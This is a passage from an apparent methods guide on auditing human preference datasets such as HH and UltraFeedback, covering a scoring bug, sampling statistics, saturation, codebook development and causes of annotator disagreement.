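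The counts themselves do not transfer to safety data. A line in the wrong language is always a defect, but a harmlessness dataset must contain harmful requests, as well as bad responses for the model to learn to avoid. Running a hate-speech classifier over all of HH would mostly measure the red-teamers' efforts to elicit harmful text. The auditor therefore has to record whether harmful text occurs in the prompt, the rejected response or the preferred response. It is most worrying in the preferred response, which is where Chehbouni and colleagues looked for it.

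### The UltraFeedback scoring error

UltraFeedback has about 63,000 prompts, each with responses from several models. GPT-4 rated every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, wrote a critique, and gave an overall score. Zephyr's developers used the overall score to decide which response counted as preferred when training their small open chat model.

Staff at Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, found the error by sorting the preferred responses by score and reading from the top. Many of the top-scored responses seemed bad. The staff then displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores and found scathing comments beside scores of 10 out of 10.

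An Argilla developer reported the bug on GitHub in November 2023, in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023). According to the report, responses that had earned the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the data with a high one ("10 or 8.0 or 7.5 who knows!"). The developer went through a few hundred responses with a score of 10 and reported that most were useless, judging by the critiques.

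Argilla narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples, roughly 3% of the prompts. While work on a fix continued, its staff built a new version of the dataset that ignored the overall score and chose as preferred the response with the highest average of the four ratings. *Introducing Notus*, Argilla's post about the model trained on this version, reports that the preferred response differed for about 30,000 of the 63,000 prompts.

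Even if each of the 2,000 bad scores had changed a preferred response, some 28,000 changes would remain, and the new aggregation rule probably caused most of them. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and instruction-following and 3 for truthfulness and honesty, while another scores 4 on the first two and 5 on the last two. The second has the higher average, 4.5 to 4.0, but a judge giving an overall score might reasonably prefer the first. As *Helpful or Safe?* points out, reducing UltraFeedback's four ratings to one verdict forces a choice between values. Ties under either rule may also explain some of the changes.

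The figure of 2,000 is approximate. To find the bad scores, another contributor ran the critiques through a model that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. But the classifier labeled one critique positive with 99% confidence, although the critique stated that the model had provided no output. The search also covered only the top-scoring response to each prompt, so it would have missed wrong scores on the other responses.

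Routine checks were unlikely to catch this. A score of 10 is valid, so a test for missing or out-of-range numbers would not flag it. Measuring a reward model's accuracy would not have helped much either. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of UltraFeedback's training pairs, and their reward models still reached 93–95% of their best accuracy. The models mostly became less certain, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The swaps were random, and the models had at most seven billion parameters. UltraFeedback's own errors all ran in one direction, which may do more harm. Argilla noticed that high overall scores seemed to go to weaker models.

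Benchmarks did not reveal the bug either. Berenstein (2024), in *From GPU-poor to data-rich*, a talk by an Argilla developer, says that the bug was overlooked when Zephyr was trained. Zephyr won 90.60% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses. Notus, which Argilla trained by nearly the same recipe on the new version of the dataset, won 91.42% but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, another chat test (7.30 against 7.34). If changing about half of the preferred responses barely moves these scores, 2,000 mistakes will not change them noticeably.

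A simple correlation would have exposed the error. Among the 9,964 records at the top of the scale, the score and the positivity of the critique had a correlation of −0.60, so higher scores tended to accompany more negative critiques. The contributor calculated this only after Argilla's reading had shown what to compare.

Reading examples can miss problems. UltraFeedback also contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark Argilla then used to test Notus. Argilla's staff had looked through hundreds of examples without noticing the overlap, and learned of it from researchers at AllenAI. A program that searched for matching prompts would have found it in minutes.

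### What an audit report should record

People have trained models on at least two versions of UltraFeedback that disagree on about half of the preferred responses. An audit report should therefore name the exact version, the download date and the field that the auditor used to identify the preferred response. It should also state the claim being examined and list which of the seven kinds of documentation the auditor obtained, requested but didn't receive, or never requested.

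The auditor's work needs the same documentation as the annotators'. Most of the questions in CrowdWorkSheets also apply to the audit's coders, such as who they were, what they knew about the subject, how much they earned, what instructions they had and whether anyone warned them about disturbing material. Many qualitative researchers would add a statement of the coders' positionality, meaning the social position and experience they bring to the data.

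The report should include the codebook with its revisions, the rule for selecting pairs, and the number of pairs read as well as the percentages. It should give each coder's decisions before any discussion and say whether the coders knew which response the annotator had preferred. Kreutzer and colleagues published their line-by-line judgments so others could recheck them. The auditor should also say who has been told about the problem. Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's maintainers and told the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr, which ran an extra experiment to test the new scoring rule.

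An entry for an invented audit of HH might read: *The auditors drew 400 of the 42,000 preferred conversations at random from the version they downloaded on 3 March. Two coders read every conversation but did not see the rejected responses. Both marked 31 as harmful, and one coder alone marked another 14. The developer supplied the final instructions to workers but no earlier drafts.* From this entry, a reader can calculate that 7.8% of the sample is harmful if both coders must agree, and 11.3% if one is enough. The reader can also tell that the audit does not measure how often workers chose the worse response, because the coders never saw the rejected ones.

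## Choosing which examples to read and how many

In the invented audit of HH, the auditors drew 400 conversations at random because they wanted to estimate a rate. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a dataset should first read pairs that are likely to have problems, since most randomly chosen pairs are ordinary. Social scientists call this purposive sampling, in which researchers choose each case for what they might learn from it.

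Good places to start are pairs on which annotators disagreed, pairs where a reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, and examples with extreme values for any number in the file, such as the score, the response length or the time an annotator spent. The UltraFeedback bug was found among the highest scores. The auditor should also read a few pairs from every source and language, however small, and look for cases that would contradict a suspicion. For example, if annotators seem to reward length, the auditor should read pairs in which the shorter response won.

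### Percentages from the wrong sample

An auditor can't tell how common a problem is from a keyword search or from a sample chosen because it was likely to contain that problem. The bug in the Argilla developer's case affected only about 3% of the prompts, but the developer found most of a few hundred top-scored responses useless because the bad scores were concentrated there.

A random sample can mislead in the same way if it comes from only one part of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues sampled pairs on which annotators disagreed. Verbosity, meaning how much detail a response gives, played a part in 38% of the disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. But annotators disagreed on about 39% of all MultiPref pairs and only 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so disagreements involving verbosity make up a larger share of MultiPref (0.38 × 0.39, or about 15%) than of HelpSteer2 (0.44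 × 0.24, or about 11%). These figures still leave out pairs where every annotator favoured the longer response.

Stratified sampling lets an auditor read extra pairs from a suspicious part of the dataset and still estimate how common a problem is overall. The auditor samples each part at random, then weights each result by that part's share of the dataset. For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 pairs have disputed labels, the auditor might read 100 disputed pairs and 100 others, and find a problem in 30 of the disputed pairs and 5 of the others. Pooling the samples without weights gives 35 out of 200, or 17.5%. Weighting them gives the correct estimate, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

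### How many readings it takes to meet a problem

If a problem occurs in a fraction *p* of the pairs, a random pair lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random pairs all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

chance of meeting the problem at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of pairs with the problem | Chance of meeting it in 50 random pairs | Random pairs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
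| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

A coder who reads fifty pairs will almost certainly find a problem that affects one pair in ten, but will probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. This assumes that the coder recognises the problem every time. A coder who notices it half the time needs to read about twice as many pairs for the same chance of finding it.

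Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, list a version of this formula among several models for planning interviews, but warn that such formulas can create "a misleading veil of scientific authenticity". They argue that interviewers rarely have a random sample and don't know in advance how common a theme is. This objection is weaker for a dataset, because an auditor can draw a random sample in seconds and only needs to decide the lowest frequency worth detecting. They also say that frequency isn't an important focus of qualitative research. That is a fair point when the auditor wants to understand a problem, because seeing one example is seldom enough.

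An auditor who finds no cases of a problem can use the same formula to estimate how common it could still be. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3%, so a sample of 100 would miss a problem that affects 3% of pairs about one time in twenty. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend a shortcut to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its risk is 3/*n*. By that limit, if an auditor found no cases in a sample of 100 from the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless part of HH, up to about 1,260 of the 42,000 could still have the problem.

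Purposive sampling can shorten the search if the auditor knows where to look. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) simulated 1,100 populations of 5,000 sources each, such as people or documents, and counted how many sources a researcher had to sample to see every code once. With 101 codes that appeared on average in fewer than a tenth of the sources, random selection generally took more than 1,000. A researcher who always found a source with at least one new code needed about 46, and one who always picked the source with the most new codes needed about 20.

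The most efficient method showed the researcher each code only one to three times on average, which leaves little chance to check a doubtful one. The simulation also doesn't count the sources it skips because they contain nothing new. That makes sense for interviews, where a short phone call may reveal whether someone has anything to add. But finding out whether a preference pair contains something new usually means reading it, so the skipped pairs count toward the auditor's workload. Searching by score, length or keyword reduces the reading only to the extent that those features predict the problem.

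### How precisely a sample measures a rate

The Wilson interval is a good way to calculate the margin of error for the small random samples typical of reading by hand. For an observed share *p* in *n* readings, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 10 of 50 pairs belong to a category, the observed share is 20% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. With 20 of 100, it runs from about 13% to 29%. Doubling the number of pairs narrows the interval by only about a quarter, and halving its width takes roughly four times as many pairs. Comparing sources takes even more. For example, 10 cases among 50 pairs from one source and 15 among 50 from another are weak evidence that the sources differ.

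Chehbouni and colleagues sampled 4,200 preferred HH conversations and judged 11.8% acceptable, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. A sample of 400 would have given a margin of about three points, which is enough to show that acceptable responses are a small minority. The other 3,800 readings are useful mainly for separate estimates by topic or group. The margin covers only sampling error. Coders' mistakes can shift the figure by more than a point, and a larger sample doesn't correct them.

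### When a few annotators wrote most of the rationales

The calculations so far treat every reading as independent evidence, but rationales often aren't independent, because annotators have habits. One annotator may write "more detailed" about almost everything, and a tenth rationale from that person adds little to the first nine.

If 200 rationales come from 20 annotators, ten from each, and rationales by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 rationales then carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. If 20% of them mention detail, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 12–31%, compared with 15–26% if all 200 were independent.

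Reading more rationales from the same annotators adds little information. Fifty rationales from each of the 20 annotators make 1,000 readings but are equivalent to about 93 independent ones, and no number of readings from this group can exceed the equivalent of 100 (20 divided by 0.2). Two rationales from each of 100 annotators are equivalent to about 167. An auditor with annotator IDs should therefore read a few rationales from each of many people.

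An auditor who draws 200 rationales at random from a finished dataset to estimate the rate in that dataset can use the ordinary confidence interval, even if a few people wrote most of the text, because their habits are part of the dataset. The auditor needs to correct for the design effect after first picking 20 annotators and then reading ten rationales from each, or when generalising to other annotators. Reading everything from the small group behind most of the early HH data would teach an auditor a lot about that group's choices but little about how other crowdworkers would have chosen.

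### Saturation

Interviewers usually continue until saturation, the point at which more interviews add nothing new, and seldom calculate the number of interviews in advance. Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss described saturation in 1967 as part of a method for building sociological theories, in which researchers deliberately look for varied cases until a category stops developing. Many later researchers use the word more loosely, to mean that new interviews have stopped producing new codes.

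In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, the best-known test of the looser version, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) analysed 60 interviews about how honestly people report their sexual behaviour. The interviewees were women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. The researchers updated their codebook after every six interviews. The first six produced 80 codes, the next six another 20, and the remaining 48 only 14. After twelve interviews they had 92% of the codes they would eventually use for Ghana and 88% of those for the two countries combined.

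The 88% is a share of the codes that the researchers found, so it leaves out any theme that never came up. A theme that one woman in a hundred would raise has a 55% chance of never appearing in 60 interviews. Guest and colleagues caution that twelve interviews probably won't be enough for a varied group or a vague topic.

Later tests mostly agree with theirs. Hennink and Kaiser reviewed 23 articles, of which 17 used real data and six used statistical models. Sixteen tests with interview data reached saturation after 5 to 24 interviews. Without the outliers, the range was 9 to 17, with a mean of 12–13. Most of the studies asked fairly similar people about a narrow topic, usually health, and Hennink and Kaiser advise against using the numbers as general rules.

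Researchers need more material to understand a code than to notice it. In one study in the review, of 25 interviews about HIV care, nine interviews yielded 91% of the codes, but researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand them fully. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) also recommends nine interviews for finding themes and 24 for understanding them, but it builds on earlier reviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

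Some researchers set a stopping rule in advance. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule in which the researcher analyses an initial set of, say, ten interviews, then stops once three more in a row add nothing new. Three is a short run, because if every further interview had a 20% chance of containing something new, the next three would still add nothing about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

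Auditors of datasets can use a longer run. If 100 random pairs bring no new code, then by the 3/*n* shortcut, probably fewer than about 3% of pairs contain anything the coder would recognise as missing from the codebook. The auditor should choose those 100 pairs in advance, because reading until some run of 100 brings no new code makes the estimated limit too low.

### Objections to saturation, and an alternative

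For some kinds of analysis, saturation may not exist. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that the idea assumes meanings are already in the text and a researcher can find them all. In their own method, reflexive thematic analysis, meaning comes partly from the reader's interpretation. Codes can split, merge or disappear throughout the analysis, so a new reading can always bring a new insight.

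They also suspect that the low numbers in saturation studies come partly from coarse codes, such as "cleanliness of facilities". They add that early saturation is almost inevitable when researchers turn their interview questions into themes. Other researchers cite the numbers without the caveats. One study of online videos about surgery for Crohn's disease checked for saturation at the eighth and twelfth videos, citing Guest and colleagues for the claim that twelve was the minimum.

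Braun and Clarke accept that saturation can make sense when the questions are structured, the participants are similar and the codes are concrete. Much of an audit meets similar conditions. "The preferred response gives instructions for a crime" is a concrete code, and a long run of pairs without a new code of this kind suggests that few remain to be found. "Annotators reward deference" is more of an interpretation, and the auditor might think of it only on a third reading of the same 50 pairs. Rereading can be a better way to find such interpretations than reading more pairs.

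Braun and Clarke suggest information power as a more useful idea. Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016) proposed it in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, arguing that the more relevant information a sample contains, the fewer participants a study needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists five factors that matter: how narrow the aim is, how closely the participants fit it, whether the study uses an established theory, how good the dialogue is, and whether the analysis looks within cases or across them.

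An auditor who uses a tested codebook to check only whether annotators mention factual accuracy needs fewer rationales than one who studies what annotators value. Rationales are weak dialogue when they are only a few words long and nobody can ask the annotators follow-up questions, so the auditor needs to read more of them. Information power gives an auditor reasons to read more or fewer rationales, but it doesn't specify how many.

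### Why interview numbers don't carry over to preference data

Twelve interviews contain far more material than twelve rationales. Guest and colleagues asked every woman 16 main questions in the same order, with up to 14 further questions and follow-ups on important answers, so each theme had many chances to come up. One code, about confiding in friends who were also sex workers, applied to 73% of the transcripts. By contrast, an annotator explaining a single choice may give one reason and leave out several others.

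By this formula, twelve interviews will almost certainly reveal a theme that half of all interviewees mention. If the same theme appears in only 5% of rationales, because annotators usually write down something else, twelve rationales have a 46% chance of containing it, and the auditor needs 59 for a 95% chance. Unlike twelve interviews, twelve rationales may also all come from the same person.

Guest and colleagues measured a code's importance by the share of interviews in which it appeared. By that measure, missing a few rare codes matters little, and 18% of the 39 least frequent codes had not appeared after twelve interviews. In a safety audit, however, a single preferred response with working instructions for a poison could be the most important finding, even if it is the only one in 42,000. An auditor could read hundreds of pairs without finding a new code and still have learned almost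 nothing about whether such a response exists.

### A plan for 500 readings

An auditor with 10,000 preference pairs and time to read 500 could use 200 readings to discover problems and 300 to measure them.

| Readings | Which pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Pairs on which annotators disagree, or on which a reward model contradicts the label | Finding disputed or mistaken labels |
| 60 | Extremes of score, length and time spent | Finding scoring errors and shortcuts |
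| 40 | A few from each source, language and prolific annotator | Finding problems that occur in one part of the data |
| 40 | Random pairs | Finding problems that nobody thought to look for |
| 300 | A new random sample from the whole dataset | Estimating how common each problem is |

The auditor reads the first 200 pairs in batches of 20, counting the new codes and revising the codebook after each batch. If the last batches still produce new codes, it makes sense to move 50 readings from the second stage to the first. Measuring with 250 pairs instead of 300 widens the interval for a category at 20% by less than one percentage point, while starting the second stage with an unfinished codebook could mean rereading everything.

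The auditor then fixes the codebook and draws the 300 from all 10,000 pairs, including those from the first stage. Leaving those out would remove many of the worst examples and make the dataset look slightly better than it is. About six of the 300 will be repeats, and the auditor codes them again from scratch. If the auditor adds a new code at this stage, they apply it to all 300 pairs, including those already read.

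A random sample of 300 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of pairs. The 95% confidence interval for a category's share of the dataset is 16–25% if 60 of the sampled pairs belong to it, and 0.3–2.9% if only three do. If the second coder's readings have to come out of the same 300, having both coders read every pair would reduce the sample to 150 pairs and widen the first interval to 14–27%, so the second coder might read only some of the pairs.

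All percentages in the report should come from the 300 random pairs. The first 200 supply examples and definitions, and may supply the only evidence of severe but rare harms. A harm that affects one pair in a thousand has a 26% chance of appearing among 300 random pairs. The auditor is more likely to find it through a targeted search.

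## Reading and coding preference pairs

In the plan for 500 readings, the auditor writes a codebook while reading the first 200 pairs, then applies it to 300 new ones. An invented pair shows how the codebook develops. A user writes, "My basil keeps wilting. What should I do?" One response is "It needs more water. Water it every morning and keep it out of strong sun." The other is "Sorry to hear that! Is the soil wet or dry, and how much sun does the plant get?" The annotator preferred the first.

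### From first notes to a codebook

The coder begins with open reading, noting whatever seems to matter without using any categories. Hiding the label at this stage helps, because a coder who knows which response won will easily find reasons why it deserved to. For the basil pair, the coder might note that the first response gives instructions but assumes the soil is dry, although too much water also makes basil wilt. The coder might also note that the second response offers sympathy and asks two sensible questions but gives no advice.

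After a few dozen pairs, the notes start to repeat, and the coder groups them into draft codes such as *direct answer*, *unchecked assumption*, *clarifying question* and *sympathy*. Each code names something another reader could point to in the text. "Annotators dislike being questioned" would be a bad code because it is a conclusion about people, and the coder would be assuming what the audit is supposed to find out.

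Next, the coder writes definitions and decides what to do with doubtful cases. An entry might read: *Clarifying question. Code each response separately. Apply when the response asks for information that would change the advice. Do not apply to closing offers such as "Would you like more tips?" If the response also gives advice, apply "direct answer" as well. Example: asking whether the soil is wet or dry.*

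Two coders then separately apply the draft codebook to pairs that neither has seen. Suppose one response reads, "If the soil is dry, water it. If it is soggy, let it dry out." One coder marks it as a clarifying question because it deals with the missing information, and the other doesn't because it contains no question. Both readings are reasonable, so the codebook needs another rule or perhaps a new code, *conditional answer*.

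A table of the codes that coders confused shows where such rules are most needed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a check in which two people sorted 120 interventions into five types, with "none" as a sixth option. One person used "synthesis and reframing" 16 times and the other 36 times. The most common confusion, on 13 items, was between that type and "data provision". Their kappa was only 0.23 even without the items marked "none". A rule for telling a new fact from a new way of presenting known facts would probably have helped more than general advice to be careful.

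Whenever a definition changes, the coders recheck the pairs they have already coded. Once the codebook stops changing, they apply it to new pairs. Codes always fit the pairs that suggested them, so counts from those pairs would make the codebook look better than it is.

Suppose the coders apply *clarifying question* to both responses in 300 fresh pairs, with these results:

| Which response asks a clarifying question | Pairs |
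|---|---|
| Only the preferred response | 12 |
| Only the rejected response | 38 |
| Both | 10 |
| Neither | 240 |

In the 50 pairs where only one response asks a question, annotators rejected that response 38 times, or 76% (95% confidence interval 63–86%). If questions made no difference, they should have rejected it about half the time. Coding only the preferred responses would have found 22 clarifying questions but would not have shown that annotators tended to reject responses that asked them. This doesn't prove that the questions were the reason, since a response that asks a question may also be shorter or contain no advice.

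### The three categories of the HH audit

Chehbouni and colleagues also built their codes from the data. They read 400 conversations from the harmless part of HH, grouped the recurring kinds of response into three categories, and applied the categories to the random sample of about 4,200 preferred conversations.

| Category | What the assistant does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains what is wrong with the request | Calls an insulting question about old people unfair and offers to talk about it | 11.8% |
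| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, fails to understand, repeats the query or asks for more information | Answers a request for perverse words with the placeholder "one of the words from the list" | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about minority groups | Offers to help a user pay an illegal immigrant off the books, then recommends a site for buying slaves | 43.7% |

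The categories are simple enough to apply thousands of times, but some conversations don't fit them. When Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the workers' prompts by topic, the groups included racist language, theft, violence and drugs, but also one they called irrelevant. One worker asked, "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" A friendly answer to that question isn't a refusal, a failure or a harm. Depending on how the coders classified such answers, the 11.8% of responses counted as acceptable either includes some that weren't real refusals or explanations, or leaves out some that were harmless.

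The "unhelpful" category also combines strings of punctuation marks, which are failures, with requests for more information, which can be the best response to an ambiguous prompt. The second basil response would count as unhelpful by this definition. An auditor who wants to know whether a dataset rewards broken output should code it separately from requests for more information.

A third difficulty is deciding what to code. HH conversations often have several turns, and the preferred and rejected versions differ only in the last response. Because red-teaming conversations continued from the more harmful response, the earlier turns often contain harmful text whichever final response was preferred. Chehbouni and colleagues sometimes describe their categories as properties of the conversation and sometimes as properties of the chosen response. Coding only the last response, with the earlier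 turns as context, would keep harms in those turns out of the count.

One person coded each conversation, and agreement was only moderate on the 400 that were checked a second time. That much disagreement is still unlikely to have reduced a true majority to the reported 11.8%.

### Less harmful and harmless

Workers only had to compare two responses, so the 43.7% doesn't mean that they mislabelled nearly half of the pairs. Suppose a user asks how to steal a car, and one response gives a vague tip while the other gives full instructions. The vague tip is still harmful, but a worker who marked the full instructions as more harmful labelled the pair correctly.

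Chehbouni and colleagues accept this and say that they did not challenge the workers' interpretation of harmlessness. They object to what they call the "illusion of choice". They argue that in about 43% of the conversations, workers could only choose between a harmful response and a less harmful one. Anyone who treats the preferred response as harmless assumes that the workers approved of it, when they had only picked the less harmful option.

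How much this matters depends on the training method. A reward model only learns to score the vague tip above the full instructions, which is the correct ranking. But some methods, including the one Chehbouni and colleagues used in their experiments, first train the language model to imitate the preferred responses, so it learns to give the vague tip.

The 43% figure also assumes that the rejected responses, which the coders did not classify, were harmful too. If a worker chose a harmful response by mistake, the rejected one may have been a good refusal, and the worker had a real choice. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only 63% of a test sample, so the harmful conversations probably include some of these mistakes. An auditor could code the rejected responses in a random sample of 200 harmful conversations to estimate the share with a harmless alternative to within about seven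 percentage points.

Developers can avoid the problem by asking annotators for both kinds of judgment. Chehbouni and colleagues describe BeaverTails, a dataset of more than 300,000 items. Its annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and then ranked pairs of answers. About 45% of the preferred answers are labeled harmful, and anyone using the dataset can use the labels to find them and decide whether to keep them. The figure is close to the one for HH but isn't independent evidence for it, because BeaverTails builds on Anthropic's red-teaming data.

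To see how other researchers had understood HH, Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset to test training methods or cited it as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable consequence of safety, whereas Bai and colleagues had presented it as a possible limitation of their data. If over 40% of the preferred "harmless" responses are failures to answer, the dataset may well cause some of the trade-off. The ranking favours well-cited papers, so the survey represents influential uses of HH better than typical ones.

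### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues coded pairs to explain why annotators had disagreed. They drew up a list of causes from 100 disagreements in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then separately coded 50 new disagreements from each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
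| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

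A disagreement can have several causes, so each column adds up to a little over 160%. Having several causes also makes agreement between coders harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues calculated kappa in a way that treats two coders as disagreeing completely if one marks verbosity and format and the other marks only verbosity. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They also calculated a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of codes, which was higher, at 0.68 and 0.62.

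Zhang and colleagues don't say how many disagreements the percentages are based on, but they almost certainly come from the 50 new disagreements in each dataset. With 50 items, every percentage has to be even, and 17 of the 18 non-zero figures are. With 100 items, about half of them should be odd. The one odd figure, 5%, is probably a slip, since 5% of 50 is 2.5.

With so few items, only the large differences are informative. Verbosity's share is 38% in MultiPref (95% confidence interval 26–52%) and 44% in HelpSteer2 (31–58%), so we can't tell whether it matters more in one dataset than in the other. The gap for pairs of refusals, 20% in MultiPref against 0% in HelpSteer2, is much too large to be chance. It arises because some of MultiPref's prompts come from the harmless part of HH.

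Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes and that annotator error plays a smaller part. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. Developers who treat disagreement as noise in training would therefore average away real differences between people.

The coding supports that conclusion less than it seems to. The abstract calls the last class "annotation errors", but the code covers mistakes in the *responses*, such as an invented fact. The list has no code for an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, and coders could hardly apply one, because such mistakes aren't visible in the pair. Two responses from different models nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder looking for a cause will usually find a stylistic one.

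An auditor who reads only pairs on which annotators disagreed can't compare them with pairs on which annotators agreed. If the responses in the agreed pairs differ just as much in verbosity, then verbosity doesn't explain the disagreements. To check, the auditor could mix 50 agreed pairs with 50 disputed ones, hide which is which, and have coders mark every difference between the responses. A difference that is much more common in the disputed pairs is more likely to be a cause of the disagreements.

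### Whether a pair shows why people disagreed

Some causes of disagreement are outside the text. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, sorts the causes into three groups: the data, the task and the annotators. A coder can often see that a prompt is ambiguous, but can't see whether the annotator's screen was confusing, whether the annotator was tired or what moral views the annotator held.

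Xu and Jurgens also cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If those contradictions are random, two people with the same views would disagree on about a quarter of items. The figure is probably lower for the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied, because they left out pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences. But a coder would still find a plausible cause for many of these accidental disagreements, since the two responses do differ.

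Knowing which words an annotator relied on may not explain their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or offensive while highlighting the words that justified their choice. The words highlighted by annotators who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those highlighted by annotators who chose the same label (0.59 and 0.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). Some pairs of annotators highlighted identical words and still chose different labels, which careless reading is unlikely to explain. They may have drawn the line between "hateful" and "offensive" in different places, but a reader can't tell from the post where each of them drew it, or why.

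*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) is the most direct test of inferring annotators' reasons from the text. In natural language inference (NLI), people read a passage and decide whether a statement about it is true, false or possibly either. In an earlier study, Jiang and de Marneffe had read items on which annotators disagreed and inferred the reasons from the wording. For the new study, 48 people labelled 122 items, including 110 of the earlier ones, and explained their answers. One of the researchers then coded the reasons again, this time from the explanations.

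The new reasons were broadly similar in kind to the old ones, but often applied to different items. Agreement between the two sets of codes was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30. The explanations also showed that annotators were sometimes answering different questions, a cause the linguists had missed. One statement claimed that a commentator had a large following because of his views on air strikes. Some people judged whether the following was large, and others judged whether his views were the reason for it. This was the third most common cause, affecting 28 of the 122 items.

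In about 13% of items, annotators also chose the same label for quite different reasons. In one item, the passage was by someone sick of winter, and the statement was "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator called the statement false because the passage was about winter, and another because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. You couldn't tell from the labels alone that these two annotators understood the statement differently.

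Part of the low agreement may come from the coding itself, since a single researcher did the second round and replaced two of the old categories with the new one. NLI is also a narrower task than choosing between chat responses. Still, the result suggests that experts who read the items can list possible causes well but are much less reliable at matching causes to items. On that evidence, Zhang and colleagues' list of causes is more trustworthy than their percentages.

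For the basil pair, the safer finding is that the prompt left out information that would change the advice, because any reader can check this. A coder who attributes a disagreement to the unclear prompt needs evidence from the annotators, because one may have been judging whether the advice was correct and the other whether the tone was friendly.

Even the annotators may find their disagreements hard to explain. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their own answers alongside the others' answers. They corrected their mistakes and marked each disagreement as an error, two answers that could both be right, the result of an earlier disagreement, or none of these. They often found the choice difficult because an answer to one question depended on answers to others. But the review let them admit mistakes that an outside coder could only have guessed at. For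 preference pairs, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) calls it difficult to tell whether disagreement comes from different opinions, low confidence or uneven work.

### Value Imprint and codes taken from theory

An auditor can also start with a theory and look for its categories in the data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) set out to measure which human values preference datasets contain. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 articles. After they removed duplicates and articles that were inaccessible, not research or not relevant to AI, 120 remained. They labeled each article with the value it mainly discussed and grouped these values into seven categories.

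Five researchers practised on HH conversations and discussed their codes, then separately coded the same 200 conversations and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. They went on to code a random sample of 6,501, giving each the one value that seemed dominant:

| Value | Share of 6,501 HH conversations |
|---|---|
| Information seeking (for immediate use) | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge (for deeper understanding) | 30.7% |
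| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on these codes and used it to classify three whole datasets. It was right about 80% of the time in testing, and people who checked 500 of its later classifications agreed with 84% of them. It did worst on empathy and well-being. Wisdom and knowledge was the largest category in all three datasets, at 34% of HH, 78% of WebGPT Comparisons (questions answered by a model that could browse the web) and 67% of Alpaca GPT-4 (instructions answered by GPT-4). Justice and rights was the smallest, at less than 2% of each. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will do badly in situations that call for empathy or a sense of justice.

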